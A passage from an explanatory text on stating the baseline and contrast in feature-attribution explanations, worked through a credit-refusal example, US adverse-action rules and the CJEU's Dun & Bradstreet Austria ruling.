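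Sarpong and Commey similarly recommend reporting several attribution methods in parallel in high-stakes fields such as medicine and finance. But if two methods also use different baselines, a reader can't tell which difference changed the scores. They therefore advise checking that the methods explain the same output and use the same features and baseline before concluding that they disagree. Keeping one method and changing only the baseline is a simpler way to show how the scores depend on the baseline.

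### What a sufficient statement contains

A sufficient statement of the contrast has four parts. The first is the output being explained and its scale, since explaining a logit and explaining a probability can produce different lists of features. The second is the alternative output, because the same baseline can serve different purposes. The third is the baseline or reference distribution and its source. The fourth is the path or averaging rule, which can change the scores when features interact.

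Sarpong and Commey propose a longer, ten-item checklist for studies that report additive attributions. It covers most of this, but researchers should also say how they defined the features and whether they rescaled the scores for display. They should report which axioms the method satisfies, how accurately they calculated the scores, and which known problems might affect the results. They should also test whether the scores change when they randomise the model's weights or the training labels, and include measures of faithfulness and stability.

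No item requires the alternative output. The first requires "the scalar output", which could be a difference between two logits, but a researcher can satisfy it by naming a single logit or probability. In their own example, Sarpong and Commey explain the probability of default in a credit model with 14 features, using 1,000 reference records from the training data. From this explanation, a refused applicant would learn that the lender had compared them with other people, but not how many of those people it would have approved.

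The example also includes no sampling error because the software calculates Shapley values exactly. The values are exact for those 1,000 records, but if the records are a sample of the training data, another sample would give slightly different scores. The description of the reference's source should therefore include how the researchers selected the records.

The table sets out a complete statement for the applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 2, whom the lender refused.

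| What to state | Required by the checklist? | Statement for the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Output and scale | Yes | The lender's score in points, 2·income − 3·debt, which is 2 for this applicant |
| Alternative output | No | 5 points, the lowest score that gets a loan |
| Baseline and its source | Yes | An imaginary applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 1, found by lowering the debt until the score reached 5 |
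| Path or averaging rule | Yes | One baseline and no averaging; each score is the weight times the difference from the baseline |

The resulting scores are 0 for income and −3 for debt. The lender could add the other barely approved applicant, who has an income of 5.5 and a debt of 2, against whom income scores −3 and debt 0. A letter to the applicant could put all this in ordinary language:

> Your application scored 2 points, and we require 5. Someone with your income of $40,000 who owed $10,000 instead of $20,000 would have scored exactly 5. Compared with that person, your debt accounts for the whole 3-point difference. Someone with your debt and an income of $55,000 would also have scored exactly 5. Compared with that person, your income accounts for the whole difference.

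The letter gives both comparisons without mentioning baselines or attributions. It also makes clear that earning more would have helped, whereas a score of 0 for income would suggest otherwise on its own. For a model with hundreds of features, the letter would have to be more complicated, and the lender would have to describe a reference group instead of one imaginary person.

### Rules for automated credit decisions

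US lenders have some freedom in how they select the reasons they give refused applicants. Under the CFPB's official commentary, a lender can compare the applicant with people near the passing score or with all applicants, or use any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either comparison. The two comparisons can give different reasons, so a lender can comply by matching whichever it prefers.

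Under the commentary, a lender also may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. But which reasons count as principal depends on the comparison. If our lender compared the refused applicant with the barely approved applicant who has the same income, it could leave income out of the notice and still follow the rule.

The commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, so a notice has little room for several long lists. It does have room for a sentence about the reference, which the rules neither require nor forbid. The CFPB's 2025 proposal to amend the regulation, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, addressed other matters, including disparate impact and special-purpose credit programmes.

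A separate law requires US lenders to disclose a credit score they used in a refusal, along with the key factors that lowered it. According to the commentary, this list does not satisfy the duty to give reasons for the refusal. The two lists explain different outputs, the score and the refusal, so an applicant who receives both needs to know which is which.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) described an explanation that does include a contrast in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court found that the company had not given her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as EU data-protection law requires. A second Austrian court, which had to enforce that decision, asked the CJEU what the company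 must disclose.

The CJEU held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, because the person has to understand the decision to contest it. The CJEU added that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result.

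This kind of explanation is a counterfactual rather than a list of scores, but it states both the foil (the different result) and the baseline (the changed data). For our applicant, it could be the sentence about owing $10,000 less. Under the US rules, the lender could write just "amount of debt".

The CJEU's remark describes a contrastive explanation that the Austrian court could accept, but does not require one. It also leaves open which change to report. The applicant could have qualified with less debt, more income or some of each, and a lender that mentioned only one of these would still have explained how a change in the data could have led to a different result.

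CK could also ask about a more unusual contrast. The information the company gave her suggested that she was creditworthy, but the phone operator had refused her because she had been assessed as not creditworthy. The CJEU said that if there really were two different results, the company had to explain the difference. The person and her data may be the same in both assessments, in which case comparing her with a baseline applicant would not explain the difference. The explanation would have to compare the two scoring procedures.

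Companies may object that stating a reference would reveal trade secrets or other customers' data. The CJEU requires a company to give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. A lender that compares applicants with real customers could therefore describe the group in its letter and let the authority or court decide who may see the records.
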